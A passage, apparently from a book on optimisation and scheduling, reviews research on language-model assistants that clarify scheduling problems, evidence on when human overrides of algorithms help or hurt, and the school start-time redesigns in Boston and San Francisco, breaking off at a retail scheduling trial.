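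The extra structure helped less with GPT-5 than with the older language models. The general chatbot found a best schedule in 11.0% of conversations with GPT-3.5, 31.4% with GPT-4.1 and 44.7% with GPT-5. The version with tools did so in 34.4%, 65.1% and 63.3%. Its score perhaps fell slightly with GPT-5 because the researchers had designed its instructions for GPT-4.1. Scores for particular language models therefore go out of date quickly, and this probably applies to OR-Clarify too.

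### Office workers and their meetings

An earlier study, *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024), began by asking 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled in one week. For each meeting, they wrote a request as if to a chatbot, then explained what they disliked about the times their ordinary calendar software suggested. Of the 114 requests, 57% didn't mention how long the meeting should last, and 28% gave no time frame. The calendars were also missing a great deal, including one participant's need to collect a child and a colleague's actual working hours.

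The researchers then built MeetMate, in which a language model turns each request into a small program that checks whether a possible time is acceptable. The model also ranks the requests in strict order of priority, based partly on their wording. In one example, it ranked a request with the word "need" first and the same request with "if possible" fourth. Each ranking was a value choice, and users couldn't see the list. Employees who worded their requests politely may therefore have got worse meeting times than those who were blunt.

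Ten of the diary-keepers tried MeetMate by scheduling meetings for an invented company. One kept saying they always wanted the first available time, but refused a late-afternoon slot the system suggested because they had started work at seven that morning. Others dropped or loosened requirements as they went along.

The language model, GPT-3, made 14 errors during these sessions. In one, a participant asked for a meeting after 11 a.m., but the code required it to start before 11. When the system made a similar error with a 24-hour limit, the participant made up a theory about how the system must be counting the hours and didn't suspect the code.

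One participant used "afternoon" to mean that a meeting should start after 1 p.m., but the code accepted any meeting that ended after noon. This error falls between a mistranslated rule and a missing one, because the participant stated the rule but not exactly what it meant. A planner who asks for "experienced" nurses or "fair" weekends leaves much more unstated.

Lawless and colleagues did not report how often people found a suitable time, because they designed the tasks to expose problems. Their participants were office workers arranging single meetings, so the study gives little idea of how well a professional planner would fare with a month's roster.

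### Descriptions that contain mistakes

People also leave things out without knowing it and get facts wrong. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who reports the factory's normal capacity and forgets the overtime already on the schedule. Even though the formulation matches the planner's description, the solver may then recommend paying another firm to fill orders that the factory could have filled itself.

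One study used a language model to rewrite problems from three existing test sets as an unsure or forgetful person might describe them, with deliberate errors and vague phrases. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the study's system solved 58% to 89% of the problems, depending on the test set, from the accurate descriptions, but only 41% to 49% from the flawed ones.

A reader can correct some errors using the rest of the text. If a manager writes that the budget is "approximately 80", for example, another sentence may give the exact total. If none does, the reader has to ask. Of the 414 flawed descriptions in the final test, 323 contained at least one error that a reader could not correct from the text alone.

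The system, called AMAO, first proposes a corrected description. A separate checker, running on GPT-5.5, then assesses whether the original text contains enough information for the corrections. The checker sent 286 of the 323 insufficient descriptions back for questions. It let 94 descriptions through without a question, but 37 of them, about two in five, lacked information. It also sent back 34 of the 91 descriptions that could be corrected from the text.

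AMAO's most heavily trained version guessed the right correction for 80.4% of the individual errors that could not be resolved from the text alone. Its training data included other descriptions produced by the same process, which may have helped. Even its correct guesses are unstated assumptions, and a manager can't tell them from the wrong ones.

When the system did ask questions, it fully repaired 90.7% of the repairable descriptions. For this test, the researchers told the system which descriptions needed questions instead of relying on the checker, and a rule-based program played the user. They also estimate that asking questions would raise the share of problems solved correctly from 47.1% to 73.2%. The estimate combines recorded results from separate experiments, so it doesn't come from running the whole system from start to finish.

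### Where simulated users make it easier

The simulated users in these studies probably know and report what they want more reliably than people do. OR-Clarify's user has a sheet of correct facts and doesn't get tired of answering questions. The simulated school stakeholders have their own utility functions in their instructions. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 played both the stakeholders and the system, which may have made the stakeholders unusually easy for the system to understand.

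She and her colleagues also tested less helpful users, who gave partial, uncertain, outdated or conflicting answers. The system still repaired about 89% to 92% of the descriptions, usually within two rounds of questions. But in all of these cases the system could get the right information if it kept asking, which wouldn't work with a planner who has forgotten about the overtime.

Multiple-choice questions could also lead people to accept a wrong answer. In OR-Clarify, none of the three suggested answers was right for about 12% of the audited questions, and the simulated user always wrote a correction in those cases. A busy manager might choose the closest option instead. When Ge and colleagues removed the space for corrections, so that the simulated user had to choose the closest option, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 44.7%, although the language model may also have asked different questions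 in the two versions.

The hidden facts in OR-Clarify came from complete written descriptions, so somebody had already put them into words. The test therefore leaves out knowledge like the charge nurse's rule, which she can't put into words, and the porters' shared car, which the manager has never heard about.

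## When people overrule the solver

Planners can use knowledge that was left out of the formulation, because they usually make the final decision on the schedule. An *override* is a planner's change to a solution the solver proposed. The charge nurse who can't state her rule can still move a colleague to a quieter night. She can also do this for no good reason, and researchers have found that some overrides made money and others lost it.

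### When an override helps

A planner with the same information and goals as the formulation can at best match a schedule that the solver has proved optimal. To improve on it, she has to know or care about something relevant that the formulation lacks, and then make the right change. Over a year, the gains from her sound changes also have to exceed the harm from her mistaken ones. If a share p of her overrides are sound and gain G each on average, and the others lose H each, overriding pays when:

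```
pG > (1 − p)H
```

Suppose the solver puts Cara on Thursday night, nobody notices the problem, and she doesn't come. The ward pays an agency nurse 300 instead of paying Cara 115, a loss of 185. The manager could have avoided this at no cost by swapping Cara's Thursday for Ana's Wednesday in advance. If the manager's typical mistake is to think that Ben is on leave and give one of his nights to Dev, which costs 10 more, one sound change saves more than eighteen mistaken ones lose. But if a sound change saves only as much as a mistaken one loses, more than half of the manager's changes must be sound to save money overall.

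An override can supply a fact, express a value choice, or do neither. The manager might take Dev off Sunday night because his certificate expires on Saturday, or because he has worked the last four Sundays and she thinks that is unfair. She might also do it because Sunday has always been Ben's night, or because she distrusts the program and rearranges something every week on principle. A change made out of habit or distrust is unjustified until somebody finds another reason for it.

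### Car parts and two opposite results

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from certain stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

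The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. A new part has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to mechanics may well have information the tool lacks. After a part has been selling for ten years, the records probably contain most of what matters.

Kesavan and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found nearly the opposite at a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. Their adjustments raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with running the system without human intervention. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, the merchants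 helped most with products that had high margins, little historical data or large suppliers.

Both trials therefore suggest that people help most where data are scarce. In the earlier trial the merchants replaced the tool's decision, while in the later one they corrected an input and left the calculation to the algorithm. This difference may explain the better result, but the trials also concerned different decisions, so they can't show whether it does.

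*Introduction to the Special Issue* also summarises Flicker (2025), which offers some support. Managers often have useful information but struggle to turn it into the right order quantity. Flicker's method takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for biases and turns it into a range of likely demand. In eight experiments, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks. The equivalent on the ward would be to tell the solver that Cara can't work Thursdays and let it find the replacement.

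### Packing boxes and staffing shops

In the warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, observed that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time. Sometimes the packer had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the packer disliked the instructions, chose not to follow them or couldn't follow them precisely, which can happen when the items fit in the box only if each is placed at exactly the right angle.

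Sun and colleagues designed a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than trying to make the packers obey. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Part of the drop in switching is almost automatic, since a packer already told to use a larger box has less reason to switch. The drop in packing time is more informative. The original instructions concentrated on filling boxes efficiently, and some of the cardboard savings required extra labour.

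The closest evidence for staff scheduling comes from Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, who studied a large grocery retailer where an AI tool forecasts demand and schedules workers. Harvard Business School's *Publications* describes their data as five years of administrative records from more than 500 stores. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) presents this research as showing how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool.

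That result is encouraging for planners, but it comes from company records, while the car-parts and warehouse studies were randomised trials. A manager who notices that the forecast leaves out a local football match may also be better at running a shop in other ways, and the two effects are hard to separate. The research was still a working paper in 2026, when *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* cited it under a new title.

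*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. But they could make results worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned. On a ward, such pressure might come from a senior doctor who wants a favourite nurse on the day shift.

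Some overrides seem to come mostly from habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who constantly postponed ordering when the system recommended an order and rushed to order when it recommended none. The researchers suspect behavioural biases.

### Do people and programs do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people and an AI system did alone and together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to fall short on tasks that involved making decisions and did better on tasks that involved creating content. When people alone were better than the AI system, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI system was better, the combination did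 worse than the AI system alone.

When an AI system makes better decisions than a person, the person could match it by accepting every answer. If people using the system do worse than it would alone, they have often overruled it at the wrong moments. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found this among judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most made overrides that were no better than random.

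McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, partly blame designers, who often focus on predicting outcomes and don't model how a recommendation will affect the person who receives it.

According to *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving their own the same weight whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. Suppose a program forecasts 20 patients for tonight, the manager expects 30, and she settles on 25. If she expects 30 because a nearby hospital has just closed its emergency department, and the program has no data on this, she should probably have stayed close to 30. If 30 was only a hunch, she should have stayed close to 20. In three experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced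 this mistake. A rostering tool could list what it takes into account, such as wages, leave and the limit on night shifts, and a manager might then notice that teaching is missing.

A roster offers less room for this kind of averaging, because Cara either works Thursday or doesn't. It is also harder to say whether the solver or the manager is better alone, since the solver is far better at finding cheap rosters and the manager knows far more about Friday mornings. The average from the 106 experiments therefore gives little guidance on whether she should override a particular shift, but it is a good reason to doubt that a human check necessarily improves a schedule.

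Wang and colleagues (2025), also described in the special issue's introduction, found a more hopeful result in a field experiment on loan applications. People and algorithms together did better than either alone in all four versions of the task. The gains were larger when the evaluators looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and used them to decide when to override it.

### Rejecting a program after seeing it fail

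People may also override a good program because they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, call this reluctance to use a superior but imperfect algorithm *algorithm aversion*. In their earlier work, most participants chose the algorithm when they had no information about its performance. Participants were much less willing to choose it after watching it make errors, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster.

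The researchers then tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. In the first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 school pupils to predict how the pupils had ranked on a maths test, with a possible bonus for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

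The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the amount of control:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People with some control also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

These participants had no information that the model lacked, so the experiments show how to get people to accept a program rather than whether people's changes are worthwhile. A software vendor could misuse the result by letting a ward manager move only two shifts a month. The manager might then accept the solver's rosters much more readily, but would be unable to fix a month in which three shifts are wrong.

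Aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and cite the wide use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. The two findings are compatible if people start out willing to use algorithms and lose confidence when they see errors. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a similar pattern among managers who forecast demand, based on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. The managers reacted more strongly to errors from AI systems and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly.

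Overconfidence is another reason people overrule the solver. *Introduction to the Special Issue* summarises an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) with 754 managers, in which 34% delegated hiring decisions to an algorithm. This rose to 50% when the managers received feedback on how good their own choices had been. Planners rarely get such feedback, because nobody runs the schedule they rejected.

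### A humane change can look like a loss

The field studies mostly judge overrides by profit, productivity or time. Those measures are reasonable for deciding which shop should stock brake pads, but much less so for assigning shifts, because workers care which shifts they get.

Suppose Ana's mother is ill, and the manager gives one of Ana's two nights to Dev. The weekly wage bill rises from 770 to 790, so a study that scored overrides by wages would record a loss of 2.6%. It would record the same loss if the manager had made the change because Ana was a friend. Over a year, such overrides might cost the hospital 1,000, and a director who saw only that figure might take away the manager's right to make them.

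Productivity has the same weakness. In another part of the dissertation, Kwon argues that inconsistent schedules may help shop managers match staff to demand, but can also increase lateness and absence and may harm employees' well-being. A manager who overrides the tool to keep someone's hours regular would seem to be matching staff to demand less well, and any improvement in attendance might appear only weeks later. Even financial measures can conflict. Kesavan and colleagues found that better forecasts did not necessarily mean better profits, so a study of forecast accuracy alone could have misjudged the merchants.

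The opposite mistake is to excuse every override that worsens the measured result as kindness, since then no evidence could count against one. A fairer evaluation would depend on the manager's reason. If she changed the roster because of a factual claim, someone can check whether it was true. If she did it for fairness or compassion, the hospital can report how much worse the result was and consult the people affected, including Dev, who now works a second night. The evaluators still have to report the 20, but they shouldn't call it an error until someone has decided whether relieving Ana was worth it.

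### Approving without looking

A manager who approves every roster unread adds nothing to it, but her signature may still change how people regard it. Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on AI-based investment advice. Customers trusted the advice more and followed it more often when a human adviser was involved, although the adviser did not improve its quality. *Introduction to the Special Issue* presents this as good news because the customers benefited from following the advice. But nurses could similarly trust a roster because their manager signed it, even if she had spent only two minutes on its thirty pages.

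There is little direct evidence on how often schedulers accept a schedule they should overrule. The closest is the Terranova study, in which every respondent accepted a schedule that the tool wrongly presented as optimal. Forecasting experiments show how strongly a proposal can influence people. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see it. Seeing the forecast made people more accurate because the model was better than they were. The same influence would do harm if the model lacked a rule that they knew.

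Pricing software can make glaring errors when nobody checks its output. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes a textbook that algorithms priced at $23 million by tracking competitors' prices. In another case, software priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who had glanced at those prices would have stopped them, but a glance isn't enough to catch the problem in a roster with Cara on Thursday, because the roster looks ordinary.

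A hospital can't tell from the number of overrides whether managers are checking the draft schedules. If a manager used to change ten shifts a month and now changes one, the formulation may have improved or she may have stopped reading the drafts. The hospital could find out by occasionally adding a deliberate error to a draft, such as scheduling a nurse during her leave, and correcting it before publication if the manager misses it.

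### Keeping a record of overrides

The cheapest improvement is to ask for a reason whenever someone overrides the solver. A list of categories and a line of free text would do, as long as planners can also mark a reason as private. After three months, the ward's record might look like this:

| Change | Times | Reason given | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara off Thursday night | 12 | She teaches on Friday mornings | Add a hard constraint until the end of term |
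| Dev off Sunday night | 4 | He worked the two Sundays before | Ask the staff, then consider a penalty for a third Sunday in a row |
| Ana and Ben swapped | 9 | "Works better" | Find out what works better |
| Second nurse on Tuesday night | 1 | A burst pipe in the corridor | Leave such cases to the manager |

A manager who has made the same correction twelve times has been doing work that one line of the formulation could do. Imdahl, in slides on human-machine interaction, likewise treats analysing deviations as a way to improve recommendations, and includes fairness among the things to examine. Programs can infer candidate rules from records of corrections, but choosing among those rules is much easier when the corrections come with written reasons.

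The swaps of Ana and Ben are the hardest case. A person with tacit knowledge may be able to say only that a change "works better", so the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that the change is useless. Using the method of the car-parts trial, the ward could follow the solver in randomly chosen weeks and the manager in the others. It would have to decide beforehand what to compare, and include measures such as missed breaks and requests to change shifts as well as wages. With only a few months of rosters, a small benefit would be hard to detect.

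The manager should also keep the right to make unplanned changes, especially where the formulation is based on little information, as with a new ward, a new nurse or a flood. If she has to ask permission each time, she may stop reporting what she knows, and the nurses may go back to swapping shifts without telling anyone.

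## Who sets the objective: school start times and shop shifts

A ward manager who moves one night shift doesn't change the schedule's objective. If the nurses object to that objective, they can at least complain to the person who chose it. In a school district or a chain of shops, the people who choose the objective may never meet the people whose days the schedule rearranges, and moving individual shifts can't settle a dispute about what the schedule is for.

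### Why Boston's schools couldn't all start at 8:30

In 2017, Boston's 125 public schools opened at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. About three-quarters of high school pupils started before 8:00, although sleep research supports later starts for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils got out after 4:00 and could be walking home in the dark in winter. According to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, parents and staff preferred start times between 8:00 and 8:30. But the district staggered the times because each bus served several schools in a morning.

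Suppose a smaller district has 180 bus routes, 60 for each of three start times, and each bus can drive one route per start time. The district then needs as many buses as there are routes at the busiest time. If every school starts at 8:30, it needs 180 buses instead of 60. Moving only the high schools, which use 30 of the early routes, also has a price:

| Start time | Routes at first | High schools move later | Elementary schools move earlier too |
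|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 8:30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 9:30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Buses needed | 60 | 90 | 60 |

To get back to 60 buses, the district has to send some younger children to school an hour earlier.

In the winter of 2016, Boston launched a national competition for better school bus routes. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT, who co-wrote *The Price of Fairness*, and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their algorithm assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and allocates buses to them. The district began using it in the summer of 2017 and cut its fleet by 7%, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. It kept using the algorithm the following year.

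Choosing the start times was harder, because every possible set of times needs different bus routes. In *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), published in the journal PNAS, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin replaced the full routing problem with cost estimates for pairs of schools. In simplified notation, their formulation is:

```
minimise     Σ p(s,t) a(s,t)  +  Σ q(s,t,s′,t′) a(s,t) a(s′,t′)
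subject to   Σₜ a(s,t) = 1      for each school s
```

The variable a(s,t) is 1 if school s starts at time t, and 0 otherwise. p(s,t) is the score for a start time at one school considered alone, based for instance on how many teenagers would have to start before 8:00. q is the estimated bus cost when school s starts at t and school s′ starts at t′. It is lower if a bus can finish at one school and still collect pupils for the other. The problem isn't linear, because the second sum multiplies variables together. The researchers used local search, which keeps changing a schedule while the changes improve it. This method finds good schedules but doesn't prove that they are optimal.

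The formulation can accommodate many different goals, so somebody has to choose them. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, earlier dismissal for young children, priority for pupils with special needs, a more equal spread of good times between racial groups, and lower costs. The plan did well by most of these measures:

| Measure | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school pupils starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
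| Elementary pupils dismissed after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White pupils starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |
| Further savings on transport each year | none | $12 million |

Before the plan, white pupils were the only major racial group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the plan, about 54% of pupils in every major racial group would have started in that hour.

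### The vote and the reversal

Boston Public Schools had consulted people for about a year. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district's presentation to the School Committee, reported engaging about 20,000 people. That figure included 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey, and about 300 people who came to 17 events. It also included more than 10,000 website views, which did not require anyone to give an opinion. A working group of 22 people included officials, head teachers and pupils, but the district listed only two members as parents.

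In the survey, parents rated how much they liked each start time from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 to 7. The district therefore learned what parents wanted, but not what they would give up to get it. Opinions also differed within schools. At one large elementary school where 76 parents answered, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

The School Committee approved the new policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and the district released the list of start times the next evening. WBUR's *Conflict Erupts Over New BPS Start Times* (2017) reports that 105 of the 125 schools were given new times. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Seventeen schools, mostly elementary or K-8 (kindergarten to about age 14), moved at least two hours earlier, and five moved at least two hours later.

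WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that the Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10 under the new schedule. One father there, a lawyer whose wife also worked, expected that his five-year-old would spend 11 hours a day at school and in after-school care.

The Henderson School's start time moved from 8:30 to 7:15. Henderson educates children with serious medical needs alongside everyone else, and one of its pupils was a three-year-old with a feeding tube whose family needed almost two hours to leave the house. The district had explicitly promised special treatment for schools with many medically fragile pupils and later starts for high schools. Henderson is also a high school, yet the district published a time that seemed to contradict its stated priorities. One mother asked whether anybody had considered taking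 the school out of the calculation, and a person reading the list could have done so.

Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and more than 80 signed up to speak at a School Committee meeting. Some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, demanded that no school's time change by more than an hour from one year to the next, and threatened to vote against the school budget. Superintendent Tommy Chang at first called the policy sound and arranged ten more public meetings, but he withdrew the new times on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the new times had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

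The withdrawal had losers too. Most high school pupils would still start before 8:00, and the district lost the further $12 million a year. The teachers' union welcomed the decision but acknowledged that it was hard news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts.

### Why families rejected the plan

Many parents learned what the plan meant for them only after the vote. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few had understood that starting high school later would mean sending younger children earlier. The law professor Ellen Goodman, in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, adds that the consultations hadn't effectively described how the shifts would affect pupils' schedules or let families try out the model.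 Drossman and colleagues likewise blame the failure on people feeling excluded. Their simulated stakeholders also raised some objections only after seeing a schedule.

Earlier disclosure would have given the district time to correct cases like Henderson. It might not have persuaded the lawyer at Mendell, who could understand the bus problem and still have nobody to collect his son at 1:55. Goodman accepts that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it.

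A change to the formulation could have helped more of them. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes the opposition to the size of the changes, with a median of one hour, and Chang's letter gives the same reason. Families arrange jobs, childcare and second buses around a school's existing hours, so even a better time can be costly for them to adopt. The modeller could have added Wu's limit as a hard constraint:

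```
| new start time − old start time | ≤ 60 minutes      for each school
```

A cap of an hour a year on changes to start times would have ruled out a single move from 9:30 to 7:15. A penalty for each minute of change would have been less strict, and would have fitted into p(s,t) without changing the rest of the formulation. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, because the existing times were unequal. The cap would also still have let the district reach 7:15 in three yearly steps, which would give parents time to adjust but wouldn't help anyone who thinks 7:15 is too early for a six-year-old.

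Some people involved suspected that privileged families were defending their good start times. When the MIT team met Joichi Ito, who had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan, they showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the public school population. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that this gave him a more nuanced picture. He came to believe that people would have found the new schedule better on the whole if they had understood its goals.

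The photograph is weak evidence, though, because it shows who had time to protest. A parent who works evenings would be missing from it however much she disliked the plan. The Boston branch of the NAACP (a leading civil rights organisation) and two other groups also opposed the schedule, and their objections appear in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would have started before 8:00 or after 9:00. The district's figure of 54% starting between 8:00 and 9:00 covers pupils of all ages. Both figures can be right, because many of those places would have gone to teenagers.

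The groups also objected to what the district was measuring. Its equity analysis checked whether the changes were spread equally across racial groups. But parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with little flexibility, so the same early dismissal would harm them more. One YMCA charged over $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6:00, and a school day that ended before 2:00 would have required more hours of care. A formulation that counts start times doesn't account for whether a family can afford this care.

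Resistance from privileged families probably explains part of the protest, but it can't explain why groups representing the people who were supposed to benefit joined in. The size of the changes and the late disclosure explain that better, and each made the other worse. If parents had seen the individual times before the vote, the district would probably have heard objections to the two-hour changes while it could still add a limit. In their newspaper article, Ito and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told readers to blame the political process that set the algorithm's priorities, and the later evidence mostly supports them on that point.

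### A spreadsheet for San Francisco's officials

In December 2020, the chief of operations for San Francisco's public schools asked Delarue for help. A state law required that, by autumn 2022, high schools start no earlier than 8:30 a.m. and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 a.m. The city's schools started at up to 18 different times. Delarue and Martin took on the project with Zhen Lian, now at Yale.

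They changed the division of labour between researchers and officials. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, describes the procedure:

1. The researchers replaced the detailed bus model with a much simpler approximation, so that the program took tens of seconds to produce a schedule. In Boston it had taken about thirty minutes.
2. They looked for schedules that were good enough to protect the bus budget, which left a few thousand options.
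3. They built a tool in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to impose constraints and see the best schedules that remained.
4. The officials explored the options, discovered which requirements mattered to them, and settled on a schedule.

By April 2021, the district had its new start times. SFUSD's *Full Fall 2021 Return with New Bell Schedules* (2021) announced that every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The schedule aligned the end of the day at many neighbouring elementary schools so their teachers could train together. It saved nearly $5.5 million a year in transport costs.

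In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin explain the approach with a mathematical model of two teams that need each other's results. Officials know the aims, but only the researchers can solve the problem. They conclude that making each team less dependent on the other matters more than making either team faster. Suppose officials have forty questions, and each takes two days because somebody has to e-mail the researchers and wait for a reply. Cutting the solver's running time from thirty minutes to thirty seconds saves about twenty hours out of eighty days. If officials can run the faster solver themselves, the forty questions take twenty minutes of computing. Speed still matters, because few officials would wait half an hour after ticking each box.

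The paper calls this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States, and reports that all 133 schools changed in 2021. According to SFUSD (2022), three K-8 schools did not move to 9:30 until autumn 2022.

It is less clear how much say families had. Drossman and colleagues write that the tools let principals and parents explore the trade-offs, but UVA Darden describes policymakers using the spreadsheet. An official who ticks a box for "no elementary school before 8:00" makes a value choice on behalf of thousands of children, as the Boston School Committee did. Unlike the committee, she can see at once what that choice costs and which schools would have to change their start times instead.

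### Satisfaction a year later

In spring 2022 the district surveyed parents and staff, about 27,000 of them according to the research paper. *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), from the paper's publisher, INFORMS, reports that a majority approved of the changes. But the survey went only to elementary and K-8 schools, so it left out most teenagers and their parents, whom the state law was meant to help.

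Patel (2023) counts 6,304 responses in *Surprise?*, a student poster based on the survey. The 27,000 may therefore be the number of people invited, which would make the response rate about 23%. That fits the poster's figures for individual schools, which range from under 10% to almost 50%. If 27,000 people were invited, the majority was of those who replied.

The average rating was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), so people were only slightly more satisfied than neutral. Averages differed by race, and two groups fell below the neutral point of 3:

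| Group | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |

Getting the preferred time made a bigger difference. Parents whose school had their first choice of the three times averaged 4.09 for satisfaction, compared with 2.73 for the second choice and 1.84 for the third. After allowing for differences between schools, satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 points for each minute the start time moved later. Parents of elementary students may simply dislike late starts. Patel found that weighting the answers to match the district's population hardly changed the average, but weighting can't correct for different response rates among satisfied and dissatisfied people in the same group.

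San Francisco still did better than Boston, because its new times took effect, but its officials had reasons to persist that Boston's lacked. A state law prevented them from keeping the old times at every school. Pupils had been studying online, so the new times began as schools reopened, when families had to rearrange their days anyway. The researchers could also learn from what had happened in Boston. Given these differences, nobody can tell how much the spreadsheet helped.

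The comparison with San Francisco casts doubt on explanations of Boston's failure that rely only on short notice or the number of schools affected. San Francisco gave families less than five months' notice, compared with about nine in Boston, and changed start times at a larger share of its schools, but its plan did not fail.

### Closing at eleven, opening at four

Boston's parents could petition a superintendent and had city councillors who would fight over the budget on their behalf. People who work shifts in shops and cafés have less influence over the software that sets their hours.

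*Working Anything but 9 to 5*, Jodi Kantor's August 2014 article in the *New York Times*, described the working hours of Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista in San Diego with a four-year-old son. Navarro rarely learned her hours more than three days before the working week began, which left her scrambling for childcare. One schedule had her finishing at 11 p.m. on a Friday, then starting at 4 a.m. on Saturday and 5 a.m. on Sunday. Retail workers call it "clopening" when the same person closes the shop and then opens it.

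This kind of scheduling software forecasts how busy a shop will be and assigns staff to match, so that the company pays for as few idle hours as possible. If it has no rule about rest, it can assign the opening shift to a worker who has just closed the shop, as readily as to anyone else. A rule that nobody who closes the shop one day may open it the next would take one line, like the ward's ban on consecutive nights.

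The day after the article appeared, Cliff Burrows, who ran Starbucks's American business, told staff that the company would end clopening and post schedules at least a week ahead. Baristas who commuted for more than an hour could ask to move to a nearer shop, and the company would revise the software to give managers more input. The promises applied to about 130,000 people.

A year later, the *New York Times* found that some baristas were still working clopening shifts and getting their schedules at short notice. A head office rule has little effect in a shop with too few staff to follow it. When only two people can lock up and one of them is ill, the manager has to break the rule, close early or find money for a third person.

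### A randomised trial in 28 Gap stores

Managers may resist such rules because they expect steadier hours to reduce sales. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues (2018) tested that expectation with the clothing retailer Gap in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*. Kesavan also worked on the car-parts trials of merchants' overrides.

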